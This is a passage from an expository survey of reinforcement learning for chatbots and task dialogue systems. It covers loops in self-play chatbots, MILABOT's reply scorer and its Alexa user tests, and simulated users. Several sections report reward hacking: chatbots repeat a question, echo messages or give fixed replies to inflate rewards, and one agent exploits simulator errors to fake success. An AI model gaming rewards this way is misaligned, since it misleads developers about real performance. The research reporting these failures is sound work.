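Xu and colleagues also asked three people to rate single replies. The raters judged 39% of the 2016 design's replies to be irrelevant, ungrammatical or senseless, and 14% to be informative and interesting. For a plain sequence-to-sequence model, the figures were 48% and 4%. This is a clearer gain on single replies than Li and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the mutual-information model. VHRED, a chatbot that draws a random code before writing each reply and was trained without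 reinforcement learning, did better than both models, with 35% and 18%. Xu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method in another language, with code they had partly written, so the original may have been better than their version. They also didn't have people talk to the plain model, so we can't tell from their test whether the 2016 method made real conversations longer.

### Loops, changes of subject and closing questions

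The fully trained chatbots still got stuck in loops, though longer ones. In one conversation that Li and colleagues print, one chatbot asks the other's name and then its age, and the other answers that it is Daniel and twelve. The second chatbot asks for the first one's name in return, and the first is also called Daniel and also twelve. The same lines then repeat, with the chatbots swapping roles each time.

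None of the three rewards does much to prevent this. Every answer fits its question, so coherence is high. Each chatbot's successive utterances differ, so the information-flow score doesn't detect the repetition. The policy's input is only the last two utterances, which don't show that the same question was asked earlier. Whenever those two are "Daniel" and "How old are you?", a policy that always writes the most likely reply will write the same one again. The length measure misses the loop for the same reason as the information-flow score, and would count the conversation as still in progress until it reached the limit.

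Li and colleagues also noticed that the chatbot sometimes switched to a less relevant topic. They saw this as a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition, which the weights can shift but not remove. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different reward, which combined the expected length of the conversation with the relevance of the replies. With reinforcement learning, 94% of their simulated conversations included a change of subject, up from 65%, but the share of poor single replies also rose, from 28% to 34%.

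The third habit was ending on a question. Asked its age, the mutual-information model says it is 16, while the fully trained model adds "why are you asking?" Asked for its full name, the mutual-information model says "I have no idea", while the fully trained model replies "What's yours?" That is easier to respond to, which probably helped in the ease-of-answering test. But it doesn't answer the question, and someone who wanted a conversation might soon find it tiresome.

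In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) rewarded this habit directly. They trained chatbots in conversation with a fixed copy of themselves, using rewards for asking questions, positive sentiment, similarity to the user's words, and avoiding repetition or toxic language. Then 100 crowdworkers chatted with the trained chatbots about anything they liked. A chatbot trained by REINFORCE to ask questions learned to repeat a single question. Of the ten chatbots trained on one reward each, it had the longest chats but the lowest total rating, 9.8 out of 28, compared with 14.1 for the best. Longer conversations are evidently not always better, which is another reason to discount the length figures from 2016.

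Combining all five rewards made them harder to exploit, but word-level REINFORCE still did not improve on the chatbot it had started from. The total rating was 13.8 after training and 14.3 before, although the language was more positive and less toxic. (A variant that also applied the reward to a learned code for the whole reply reached 14.5.)

Even the coherence score can fail as a training reward. DialoGPT is a chatbot that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, using a transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve it with policy gradients, using only the backward model's probability as the reward. The reward rose steadily, but the chatbot learned to repeat the message it had just received, because the backward model can most easily predict a message from a copy of it. The researchers had not seen this with recurrent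 networks, and suspected that transformers get stuck in such solutions because of their flexibility. They went back to generating 16 replies and choosing the one with the best backward score.

The 2016 reward gives some protection against parroting. An exact echo is often an unlikely reply, so the forward half of the coherence score penalizes it. The supervised model that supplies this score also discourages language drift, the loss of normal language in pursuit of reward. The information-flow score gives limited protection because it compares a chatbot's lines only with its own earlier ones. It does not penalize echoing until the echoes make a chatbot repeat itself.

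Later chatbots had similar problems with rewards that were learned rather than written by hand. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), researchers trained BlenderBot to score well on learned measures of reply quality, and it typically learned to copy the conversation or give one fixed reply to everything. Reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, is still a significant problem in long conversations between language models, according to *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a study of self-play training for social skills.

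Li and colleagues concluded that a reward written by hand can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people. Li's dissertation adds that this would be costly and hard to scale up, and instead takes the reward from a classifier trained to tell human replies from machine ones.

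## Choosing among ready-made replies: the MILABOT system

Li and colleagues' chatbot wrote its replies word by word, so it had infinitely many possible actions. Another way to build a chatbot is to have other programs propose complete replies and train a policy only to pick one. Q-learning can easily compare a couple of dozen candidates. But the candidates change at every turn, so the network can't have a fixed output unit for each one, as the film-ticket DQN did for each act on its list.

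### Scoring an action by its text

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) dealt with this by making the text of the action an input to the network. Its setting was text games, where the player reads a scene description and picks one of several written options.

Their design has two separate networks. One turns the words of the scene into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the words of an option. The Q-value is the inner product of the two lists:

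Q(s, a) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

where u is the list for the scene s and v is the list for the option a. If the scene becomes (2, −1), an option that becomes (3, 1) has a Q-value of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one that becomes (−1, 2) has a Q-value of −4. The option network runs once for each option, so the number of options can vary, and it can score an option that never came up in training.

The rest is ordinary Q-learning with a replay buffer. In one scene, the people around the player suddenly look up in terror and flee the street. The trained network gave a Q-value of 16.6 to looking up and −21.5 to ignoring them and walking on.

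He and colleagues used two games. *Saving John* offers up to four options at a time, and *Machine of Death* offers up to nine and includes chance events. The researchers scored every ending by hand, from −20 to 20 in the first game and from −20 to 30 in the second. The two-network design averaged 18.7 in *Saving John* and 11.2 in *Machine of Death*. The best DQNs that read the scene and options through a single network scored 9.0 and 5.2, and random play scored about −7 and −8. Eight people averaged −5.5 in their first attempts at *Machine of Death* and 16.0 after some practice.

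Two people then reworded the options in *Machine of Death*. Without retraining, the network still averaged 10.5, so it had not simply memorised the original strings. The rewording barely lowered the single-network DQNs' scores either, so separate networks seem to help mainly with learning the game. Both games use a vocabulary of only about 2,000 words, and their writers made sure there was always a sensible option.

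### Twenty-two programs and one selector

A team at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms built MILABOT for the 2017 Alexa Prize, a university competition in which members of the public chatted with the entries through Amazon's voice assistant. After a chat, users could score it from 1 to 5. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the system.

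MILABOT had 22 programs, called response models, that could propose replies at every turn. Alicebot and Elizabot fill in templates, and Elizabot is based on ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Evibot passes questions to an Amazon question-answering service. Initiatorbot asks one of 40 opening questions, such as whether the user has pets. Others retrieve Reddit comments, newspaper readers' comments, web search results or one of about 2,500 fun facts. VHRED can write its own replies, but MILABOT uses it only to rank retrieved ones. Only one program writes word by word, and it produces only follow-up questions.

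When a user named a Star Wars film as a favourite, MILABOT chose to ask what the user had liked about the film's robots. The other candidate replies included the dialling code for Antarctica and "How does that make you feel?"

If a user asks for the system's name, requests a story or asks a factual question that Evibot can answer, MILABOT gives a priority reply without using the learned policy. Otherwise, the policy scores every candidate reply.

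The scorer receives 1,458 numbers that describe the conversation and one candidate reply. They include averaged word vectors for the reply and for recent utterances, measures of word overlap between the two, the type of the user's last dialogue act, and which program proposed the reply. The team left out the speech recogniser's confidence so that no policy could win just by handling recognition errors better. The scorer also had to finish within 150 milliseconds, which ruled out large recurrent networks.

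The scoring network has five layers, counting the input. The 1,458 input numbers feed 500 hidden units, which feed 20 more, which feed five probabilities, one for each quality label from "very poor" to "excellent". The last layer combines the 20 units and the five probabilities into a single score. The network has about 740,000 weights, nearly all between the first two layers.

To show why the policy should look beyond the next turn, Serban and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to talk about politics. A joke may please the user for one turn, but the system can't debate politics and will soon disappoint them. A short news item is less fun but may lead to factual questions, which the system is better at answering.

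### Five ways to train the scorer

**Crowd labels.** The team showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the end of a recorded conversation and four candidate replies. The workers rated each reply from 1 to 5, producing 199,678 labels. Because workers tended to overrate vague replies that would become irritating with repetition, the team lowered some of the labels for four of the programs and for replies made up only of very common words. The scorer learned to predict the label, and its last layer computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the five ratings. If those probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 3. This method ignores everything after the current reply, but it supplied the starting weights for the other four methods.

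The second method used a reward learned from 4,340 conversations that users had rated. The team fitted a linear model with 23 inputs to predict the user's rating from the conversation so far and the latest reply, though its predictions were not very accurate. They then adjusted the scorer to match these predictions.

**Off-policy REINFORCE.** The third method learned from users' scores directly. Basic REINFORCE needs fresh conversations, but MILABOT's team had a few thousand old ones with earlier versions of the system, and corrected for the difference with importance weights. The update for the reply aₜ, which an old policy gave after the conversation hₜ, is

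Δθ ∝ cₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) · rₜ

cₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Suppose the old policy gave a reply with probability 0.2, and the new one would give it with probability 0.4. The reply is then half as common in the logs as it would be under the new policy, so it counts double. This works only if the old policy sometimes tried alternatives and the logs include its probabilities.

The exact weight is the product of these ratios over all turns up to t, because the new policy might also have been more or less likely to reach that point in the conversation. But these products vary so much that a handful of conversations would dominate training. Ten turns with a ratio of 1.5 give a weight of about 58, and ten with a ratio of 0.5 give about 0.001. The team kept only the ratio for the current turn, which makes the estimate biased but much less noisy.

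They also divided each user's score equally among the turns, so a ten-turn conversation with a score of 4 is worth 0.4 per turn. A turn got zero instead if the user's next utterance was negative. This shaping can change which policy is best because it is not potential-based. Since the rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, an update either makes the recorded reply more likely or leaves its probability unchanged.

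**REINFORCE with the learned reward.** The fourth method is the same, except that the linear formula's prediction replaces the share of the user's score.

**Q-learning in a simulated conversation.** The fifth method was a compromise. Crowd labels are plentiful but only judge single replies, whereas user scores measure the right thing but are few and depend on much besides the replies. The team therefore built a simulator from recorded conversations, which they call the Abstract Discourse Markov Decision Process. It reduces the user's last utterance to three properties: one of ten dialogue acts, a sentiment (negative, neutral or positive), and whether the utterance consists only of very common words. That gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 abstract states. A simulated turn goes as follows:

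1. The simulator picks a random recorded conversation whose last user utterance matches the current abstract state.
2. The policy reads the full text of that conversation and chooses a reply from the candidates.
3. The crowd-label scorer supplies the reward, which is its expected label on a scale from −2 for "very poor" to 2 for "excellent".
4. The simulator draws one quality label at random from the scorer's five probabilities.
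5. Three small networks use this label, the conversation and the reply to predict the act, sentiment and generality of the user's next utterance. The simulator draws the next abstract state from their predictions.

The next turn then starts from a different recorded conversation, so a chat about rabbits may turn into one about elections. The simulator doesn't have to generate the user's utterances, which Serban and colleagues thought might be as hard as generating the system's, but it can't represent anything that depends on staying on one subject.

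After training on 499,757 recorded transitions, the three networks' predictions were still, on average, as uncertain as a guess among 19.5 equally likely states, compared with 23.9 for a guess based on overall frequencies. The policy also gave little weight to later rewards. The team tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and even at 0.5 a reward three turns away counts for only an eighth of its value.

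Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, later analysed the errors of this kind of simulator. One of them comes from treating different conversations as the same state. It can put the Q-values off by up to

2γε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest difference in true value between two conversations in the same group. The limit is 2ε for a discount factor of 0.5 but 18ε for 0.9, so a crude simulator is safer with a short horizon. The other errors come from having too little data, from data that another policy collected, and from the restrictions of the model itself.

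The same paper compared MILABOT's Q-learning policy, which used the whole conversation, with one that used only the 60 abstract states. The replies chosen using only abstract states had an average crowd label of 1.85, against 2.63 for MILABOT's policy. The abstract states were detailed enough to predict roughly how a user would react, but far too coarse for choosing a reply.

### A small change to the scorer

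Reinforcement learning played a smaller role in MILABOT than the paper's title suggests. To avoid overfitting, the team let Q-learning adjust only the weights that feed the final score. Judging by the layer sizes, there are 25 of these, plus perhaps a constant. All the other weights kept the values learned from the crowdsourced labels. REINFORCE also adjusted only weights near the output.

In offline tests these adjustments made little difference. The average crowd label of the chosen replies was 2.63 for the crowd-label scorer, 2.61 for REINFORCE and 2.64 for Q-learning. Even in the simulator it had trained in, Q-learning had a slightly lower average return than the crowd-label scorer (−6.54 against −6.46).

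However, the policies favored different kinds of replies. REINFORCE strongly preferred Alicebot's safe replies, while Q-learning more often picked search results, fun facts and newspaper comments, which are more informative but can go badly wrong. Serban and colleagues suggest that Q-learning could take this risk because it had learned in simulation how to recover from a bad reply. With such a short horizon and so few adjustable weights, it could only have learned a very simple kind of recovery.

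Importance weights can also estimate how users would score a new policy before anyone talks to it. REINFORCE had the highest estimate, at 2.45 against 2.08 for Q-learning. But REINFORCE had been trained to maximize this same biased estimate, so the comparison favoured it. The estimate for the second method was 0.94, below the lowest score a user could give.

### Three tests with Alexa users

The team ran three live tests in July and August 2017, assigning each user to a policy at random. They counted only first-time users who gave a score, and people who left in frustration probably often didn't. The first test included all five learned policies and a hand-written rule, which used Evibot's reply if there was one and Alicebot's otherwise. The other two tests compared only REINFORCE and Q-learning. In the table, ± marks 95% confidence intervals. The papers count single utterances, so the lengths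 here are half of theirs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) makes the same conversion.

| Test | Policy | User score | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29 July to 6 August) | Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 15.9 ± 3.0 |
| | Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 17.5 ± 4.0 |
| | Learned reward | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 13.9 ± 2.5 |
| | REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 18.8 ± 3.6 |
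| | REINFORCE, learned reward | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 17.3 ± 5.8 |
| | Q-learning | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 15.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2 (6 to 15 August) | REINFORCE | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 17.2 ± 1.9 |
| | Q-learning | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 15.9 ± 1.8 |
| 3 (15 to 21 August) | REINFORCE | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 15.5 ± 2.5 |
| | Q-learning | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

Each policy received about 200 ratings in the first test, 600 in the second and 300 in the third. (The two MILABOT papers disagree about some of these numbers, but these fit the confidence intervals.)

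The main result is Q-learning's score of 3.15 in the first test. Serban and colleagues report that its conversations lasted 14.5 to 16.0 turns. All teams in the semi-finals averaged a score of 2.92 and 11 turns, while the finalists averaged 3.31 and 13 turns.

Q-learning's lead in the first test was the only significant difference in user scores, and it was narrow. The team used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Judging by the published intervals, a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the comparison with the hand-written rule, just above the usual threshold for significance. This was also one of five comparisons. REINFORCE was ahead in the second test and the two were level in the third, with no significant difference in either. Over all three tests, Q-learning averaged 3.00 and REINFORCE 3.02, weighted by the number of ratings.

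Serban and colleagues suggest that the users had changed. Many of the earlier users seemed to be children, who may have enjoyed riskier replies during the summer holidays, while the adults who used the system later may have been less forgiving. They did not test this possibility, and chance explains the results just as well. When six policies are compared in a small test, the top score is usually partly due to luck, so the winning policy tends to do worse the next time.

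They also concluded that both policies were substantially better than all the others. For REINFORCE, this conclusion relies on comparing its scores in the later tests with the other policies' scores in the first. The team warned against such comparisons because the users had changed and the system had changed slightly. REINFORCE and the hand-written rule had the same score in the only test that included both.

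The crowd-label scorer chose replies with much better labels than the hand-written rule did (2.63 against 2.25), but users gave it a slightly lower score. Choosing better individual replies evidently did little to improve the conversation as a whole, at least at this level of quality.

The opening question may have mattered as much as the policy. Conversations with the two best policies averaged 3.17 when Initiatorbot asked about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it asked about news or politics. That gap is nearly as large as Q-learning's lead over the hand-written rule.

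### Poor candidates

About 46% of the replies that the crowd-label scorer picked were labelled "poor" or "very poor", and only about 8% "excellent". This was still a large improvement on picking at random, which gave about 30 percentage points more "very poor" replies.

Some of these were the scorer's mistakes, since its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the crowd's labels. At other turns, all the candidates may have been poor. If 30% of turns have only poor candidates, at least 30% of replies will be poor, however the selector is trained. Serban and colleagues saw room for improvement in both the scorer and the candidates, but their figures don't show how many poor replies were due to each.

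MILABOT had a program for turns when the others failed, with 35 stock replies such as "Could you repeat that again". The classifier that chose among these replies was hardly better than chance. Users' scores could not fix this because they changed only the selector, which chose among the programs. A low score could make the selector avoid a program but could not improve that program's replies.

One advantage over Li and colleagues' method, though, is that training for reward could not damage the grammar, because people had written most of the candidate replies.

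### Clusters of sentences as actions

Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, went back to a DQN with a fixed list of outputs and grouped sentences so that each group counts as one action. They took 17,877 conversations, containing 124,469 different sentences, from Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between people. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and used a standard clustering method to divide the sentences into 100 groups. One group is mostly about food, and another is mostly about dogs and cats.

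At each turn the agent gets 20 candidates, made up of the reply that the person in the recording gave and 19 random sentences from the data. It earns 1 point for picking the real reply and loses 1 for picking any other. If several candidates belong to the chosen group, it picks one of them at random. Even with this random choice, an agent that always chose the right group would find the real reply 91% of the time if the groups were of equal size.

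The trained agents did far worse on new conversations. A single DQN picked the real reply in 8.3% of turns, compared with 4.6% for random choice and 13.2% for a sequence-to-sequence model. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues then grouped the conversations into 100 clusters as well and trained a separate DQN on each. At test time, another network predicted which agent's conversation would earn the highest reward, and the system used that agent. This ensemble picked the real reply in 31.7% of turns.

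Its agents had done far better on the conversations they trained on. The training and test sets had only 720 sentences in common, and Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suspect that a much larger collection is needed. Much of the ensemble's gain may come from the network that chooses among the agents, which had already learned to tell real conversations from ones with random replies mixed in. The researchers did not check this by having the network score the 20 candidates on its own.

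Fifteen judges also read 100 conversations in each version and rated the ensemble significantly above the sequence-to-sequence model for fluency, interest and consistency. But nobody had talked to either system. In both training and testing, the other speaker's lines came from recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the agent said. A good reply could not lead to a better conversation later, so Q-learning had little to learn beyond recognising the recorded reply, which would not be among the candidates in live use.

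## Simulated users as the training environment

Recorded conversations, including the ones that the sentence-cluster agents practised on, can't show how a new policy's conversations would end. Suppose a log shows a film-search system asking for the actor and the caller naming Jim Carrey. If a new policy asks for the decade instead, the log doesn't show what the caller would have answered. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* that two policies will get different sequences of replies.

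Logged conversations can be enough to train a system that has few choices. NJFun learned from 311 calls because it had only two options at a time and had tried both at random. The film-ticket task has 39 system acts, which allow about 90 million sequences of five acts, and Li and colleagues had only 280 annotated conversations. Real people can respond to anything the system tries, but few would sit through thousands of conversations with a system that starts out incompetent. Most researchers therefore trained their policies on a user simulator.

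### A goal and an agenda

The simplest early simulators, including the one Levin and colleagues used, predicted the user's next act from the system's last act alone. These simulated users had no goal, so they could easily contradict themselves. In 2007 Jost Schatzmann and colleagues proposed the agenda-based simulator, which splits the user's state into a goal and an agenda. The goal, which is hidden from the system, lists what the user wants and what the user needs to find out. The agenda is a stack of the dialogue acts the user still intends to perform, with the next one on top.

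Li and colleagues built their film-ticket simulator this way, and it works as follows:

1. The simulator draws a goal at random from a list that Li and colleagues extracted from their recorded conversations. In one example, the user wants two tickets for *Deadpool* at 4 pm today in Birmingham, Alabama, and needs to know which theatre is showing it.
2. The user speaks first. The opening act is usually a question that includes at least one constraint, and the film's name if the user knows it. Here the user asks which theatre is showing *Deadpool* at 4 pm.
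3. After each system act, a set of rules pushes new acts onto the agenda or removes ones that no longer apply, and the simulator takes its reply from the top. If the system asks how many tickets the user wants, the rules push inform(numberofpeople=2), which becomes the reply. If it asks about something that the user also wants to know, the user returns the question. If the slot isn't in the goal at all, the user doesn't care.
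4. An error model corrupts some of the replies to imitate mistakes in language understanding. It can change the type of act, delete a slot, replace a slot's value, or replace both the slot and its value.
5. If the system has its own language-understanding component, the simulator sends it a sentence instead, and that component makes its own mistakes. A template supplies the sentence if there is one for the act. Otherwise an LSTM writes a sentence with gaps, and the program fills in the values.
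6. When the system announces that it has booked the tickets, the simulator checks that the agenda is empty and that the tickets meet every constraint.

A dialogue counts as a failure if no film in the database satisfies the user's goal, even when the system correctly reports that there is no match, so a perfect agent would still score below 100%.

The goal and the agenda keep the simulated user consistent throughout the conversation. Many researchers call this design rule-based, but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes it as a probabilistic framework in which the agenda pushes and pops can be random. Li and colleagues implemented it with hand-written rules.

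Li and colleagues' simulated user never changes its mind, and its English is odd. In the *Deadpool* example it says "I need tickets at al", where "al" is Alabama. The odd wording doesn't affect a policy that sees only dialogue acts, but a policy that reads the words can come to depend on them, as KB-InfoBot's end-to-end version did. A simulator learned from data would need fewer rules, but they warned that an agent could exploit its errors to make failed conversations look successful, as one negotiating agent later did.

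### Changing the user, the task and the error rate

A policy that does well with one simulated user may do badly with another. Casanueva and colleagues tested this with PyDial, an open-source dialogue toolkit from Cambridge. Their agenda-based simulator has 26 parameters, such as how often the user repeats something, and draws new values for every conversation. They used three domains (restaurants in Cambridge, restaurants in San Francisco, and laptops) under six conditions each, for a total of 18 tasks. The error rate was 0%, 15% or 30%, depending on the condition. One condition had "unfriendly" users, who volunteered almost no information, and two had no action masks to block unsuitable actions.

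They compared DQN with three other learning methods. GP-SARSA estimates values with a Gaussian process, the kind of method Gašić and colleagues had used with live callers. A2C and eNAC are policy-gradient methods. A2C uses a learned value estimate as its baseline, while eNAC scales its steps by how much they change the action probabilities. The table gives success rates after 4,000 practice conversations, averaged over the six conditions.

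| Policy | Cambridge (3 search slots) | San Francisco (6) | Laptops (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 94.4% | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| DQN | 91.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| eNAC | 87.6% | 74.5% | 69.4% |
| A2C | 72.8% | 38.2% | 34.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 96.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% |

The hand-written policy earned more reward than every learned one on 15 of the 18 tasks. The three exceptions were all Cambridge restaurant tasks in conditions with errors. After 10,000 conversations, DQN had the highest average reward of the four learners, at 7.8, but the hand-written policy averaged 9.8. Its rules used the belief state, which made it a much stronger baseline than the fixed-order rules in the film-ticket experiment.

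Among the learners, GP-SARSA or DQN earned the most reward on five of the six Cambridge tasks. On the two larger domains, eNAC earned the most on every task with action masks but on none without them. Without masks it had many more acts to try, and the value-based learners needed fewer conversations to rule out the bad ones. DQN was also erratic. On San Francisco restaurants without errors, it succeeded 65% of the time with masks and 84% without them, although masks should make learning easier.

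Some methods did much worse with unfriendly users. In the laptop domain with a 15% error rate, GP-SARSA's success rate fell from 68.3% with standard users to 39.5% with unfriendly ones, and DQN's fell from 61.1% to 45.5%. eNAC's hardly changed (76.6% to 75.8%). Each policy was trained and tested with the same kind of user, so the drops show how much harder unfriendly users are to learn from or to serve.

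Casanueva and colleagues also trained policies at one error rate and tested them at another. The next table shows average rewards on the San Francisco restaurant task, where a success adds 20 points and each turn subtracts one.

| Method | Trained at 15%, tested at 15% | Trained at 0%, tested at 15% | Trained at 0%, tested at 0% | Trained at 15%, tested at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 6.9 | −6.8 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
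| DQN | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| eNAC | 8.6 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.9 |

Policies trained with errors also did well without them, but training without errors often did not prepare policies to handle them. GP-SARSA, the best learner overall, lost almost 14 points when it first encountered errors. A system that must learn in simulation should therefore train with simulated users who are at least as difficult as the real ones.

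### Learning the user from real conversations

Another approach is to learn the simulator while the system is in use. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, applied this to film tickets. They extended Dyna, the 1990 method that Zhao and Eskenazi's hybrid agent resembled, by giving a DQN a second neural network that imitates the user. This network takes the state of the conversation and the system's last act, and predicts the user's next act, the reward, and whether the conversation is over. Peng and colleagues first trained it on the 280 recorded conversations. Each round of training then has three stages:

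1. The agent holds a conversation with a real user, stores it in a replay buffer, and updates its Q-values from that buffer.
2. The training program updates the learned user on the same real conversations.
3. The agent holds K conversations with the learned user, stores them in a second buffer, and updates its Q-values after each one.

In the main experiment, the film-ticket simulator stood in for the real user. A plain DQN needed about 180 conversations with it to reach a 50% success rate, while an agent with K = 10 needed about 50.

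Peng and colleagues then trained agents with real people. After 100 conversations, the agent with K = 10 succeeded 55.6% of the time and the plain DQN agent 0%. After 150, the figures were 64.2% and 40.8%. The advantage is large, but each agent had only two training runs. The 0% is also surprising, because plain DQN had reached 43% after 100 conversations with the simulator. People may have given up sooner than the simulated user did. In one printed conversation, the DQN agent keeps asking the simulated user for the theatre and the start time, which the user is trying to find out, and the user returns the questions until the turn limit. In a similar conversation, a person gave up and said the ticket was no longer needed.

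The method depends on how good the learned user is. Peng and colleagues found that even poor practice conversations helped at first but were likely to hurt a competent agent, so they reduced K late in training. *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when K is not reduced. The table compares success rates in the two papers, which both used the film-ticket simulator as the "real" user. For every real conversation, the practising agents had ten simulated ones in Peng and colleagues' experiment and nine in Su and colleagues'.

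| Agent | Peng and colleagues, round 100 | Round 300 | Su and colleagues, round 100 | Round 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 42.6% | 64.8% | 44.7% | 78.7% |
| Practice with a learned user | 66.2% | 78.4% | 57.3% | 48.0% |
| The same, but the learned user is never updated | 58.8% | 64.1% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Practice filtered by a discriminator | – | – | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The learned user predicts the reward as well as the replies, which probably makes its errors worse. If it wrongly predicts success after some act, Q-learning favours that act because the algorithm maximises estimated value. A real conversation would expose the mistake, but with nine simulated conversations for each real one, the correction may come too slowly. If the learned user is never updated, it repeats the mistake throughout training.

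Su and colleagues added a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The agent practises only on simulated conversations that the discriminator can't classify, meaning those it rates as having a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 of being real. This prevented the collapse. The agent trained this way also did significantly better than the other two in tests with people. However, those tests used the agents from round 100, and in simulation plain DQN had overtaken the discriminator-trained agent by round 300.

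It's also unclear whether the filtering caused the improvement. A version with an untrained discriminator, which would probably have let nearly everything through, scored 74.0% at round 300. Each of Su and colleagues' figures comes from only 150 test conversations, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

### Language models in the user's role

In 2018 *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* called the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of this kind of training. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure the gap. Large language models seemed likely to close it, since they write fluent English and need only a written description of the customer and the goal. They now simulate the user in τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles airline or retail requests by talking to a customer and changing a database. But *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented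 Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had seldom compared simulated users directly with human ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, and completed 77.8% with the most helpful of them.

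The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Models tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. Models were also less likely to blame the agent for its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues combined such measures with differences in ratings and success rates into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models may do better, but outside the GPT family, stronger models were not reliably more realistic.

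Four models trained specifically to act as users or to sound human didn't close the gap either. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because the models often failed to follow the task instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

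The simulator can even change which failures developers see. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. The success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, and compared 45 failed conversations with simulated users to 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, usually through a misunderstanding or by carrying out only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on the simulator would spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

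The gap between simulated and real success rates also varied with the users' dialect. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Seshadri and colleagues also concluded that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. This is less convincing, because they defined the hardest tasks as those the agent failed in all five simulated runs. Some of those failures were probably partly bad luck, so the agent would also have done better in a second set of simulated runs. The same effect can't easily explain the gap on tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% of the time with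 American users.

Developers now use these simulated users to train agents as well as to test them. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer while a smaller model learns from whether each task succeeds. Across nine τ-bench domains, this raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B from 22.7% after imitation training to 34.7%, and that of Qwen3-14B from 25.4% to 42.5%. The customers in the tests are simulated too, so these figures don't show how much of the gain would remain with real customers.

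Earlier results are mixed on whether training with simulated users helps with real ones. The film-ticket DQN still outperformed the rule-based agent when people replaced the simulator, and an agent that has learned to use its tools correctly should benefit any customer. But an agent trained with customers who always volunteer their order numbers is unlikely to learn to ask for them, and in the 2013 Cambridge trial, policies trained on simulated callers did worse with real callers than a policy trained on far fewer real calls. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Running the same check on an agent before and after its simulated training would measure how much the training helps real users.

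## Where the reward came from

A simulated user has a goal that the training program can look up, so the program can check at the end of the dialogue whether the system met it. The usual reward for task-oriented systems, such as 20 points for success minus one per turn, depends on this check. Researchers who pay people to call can assign each of them a goal, but when a member of the public calls a real service, only the caller knows the goal.

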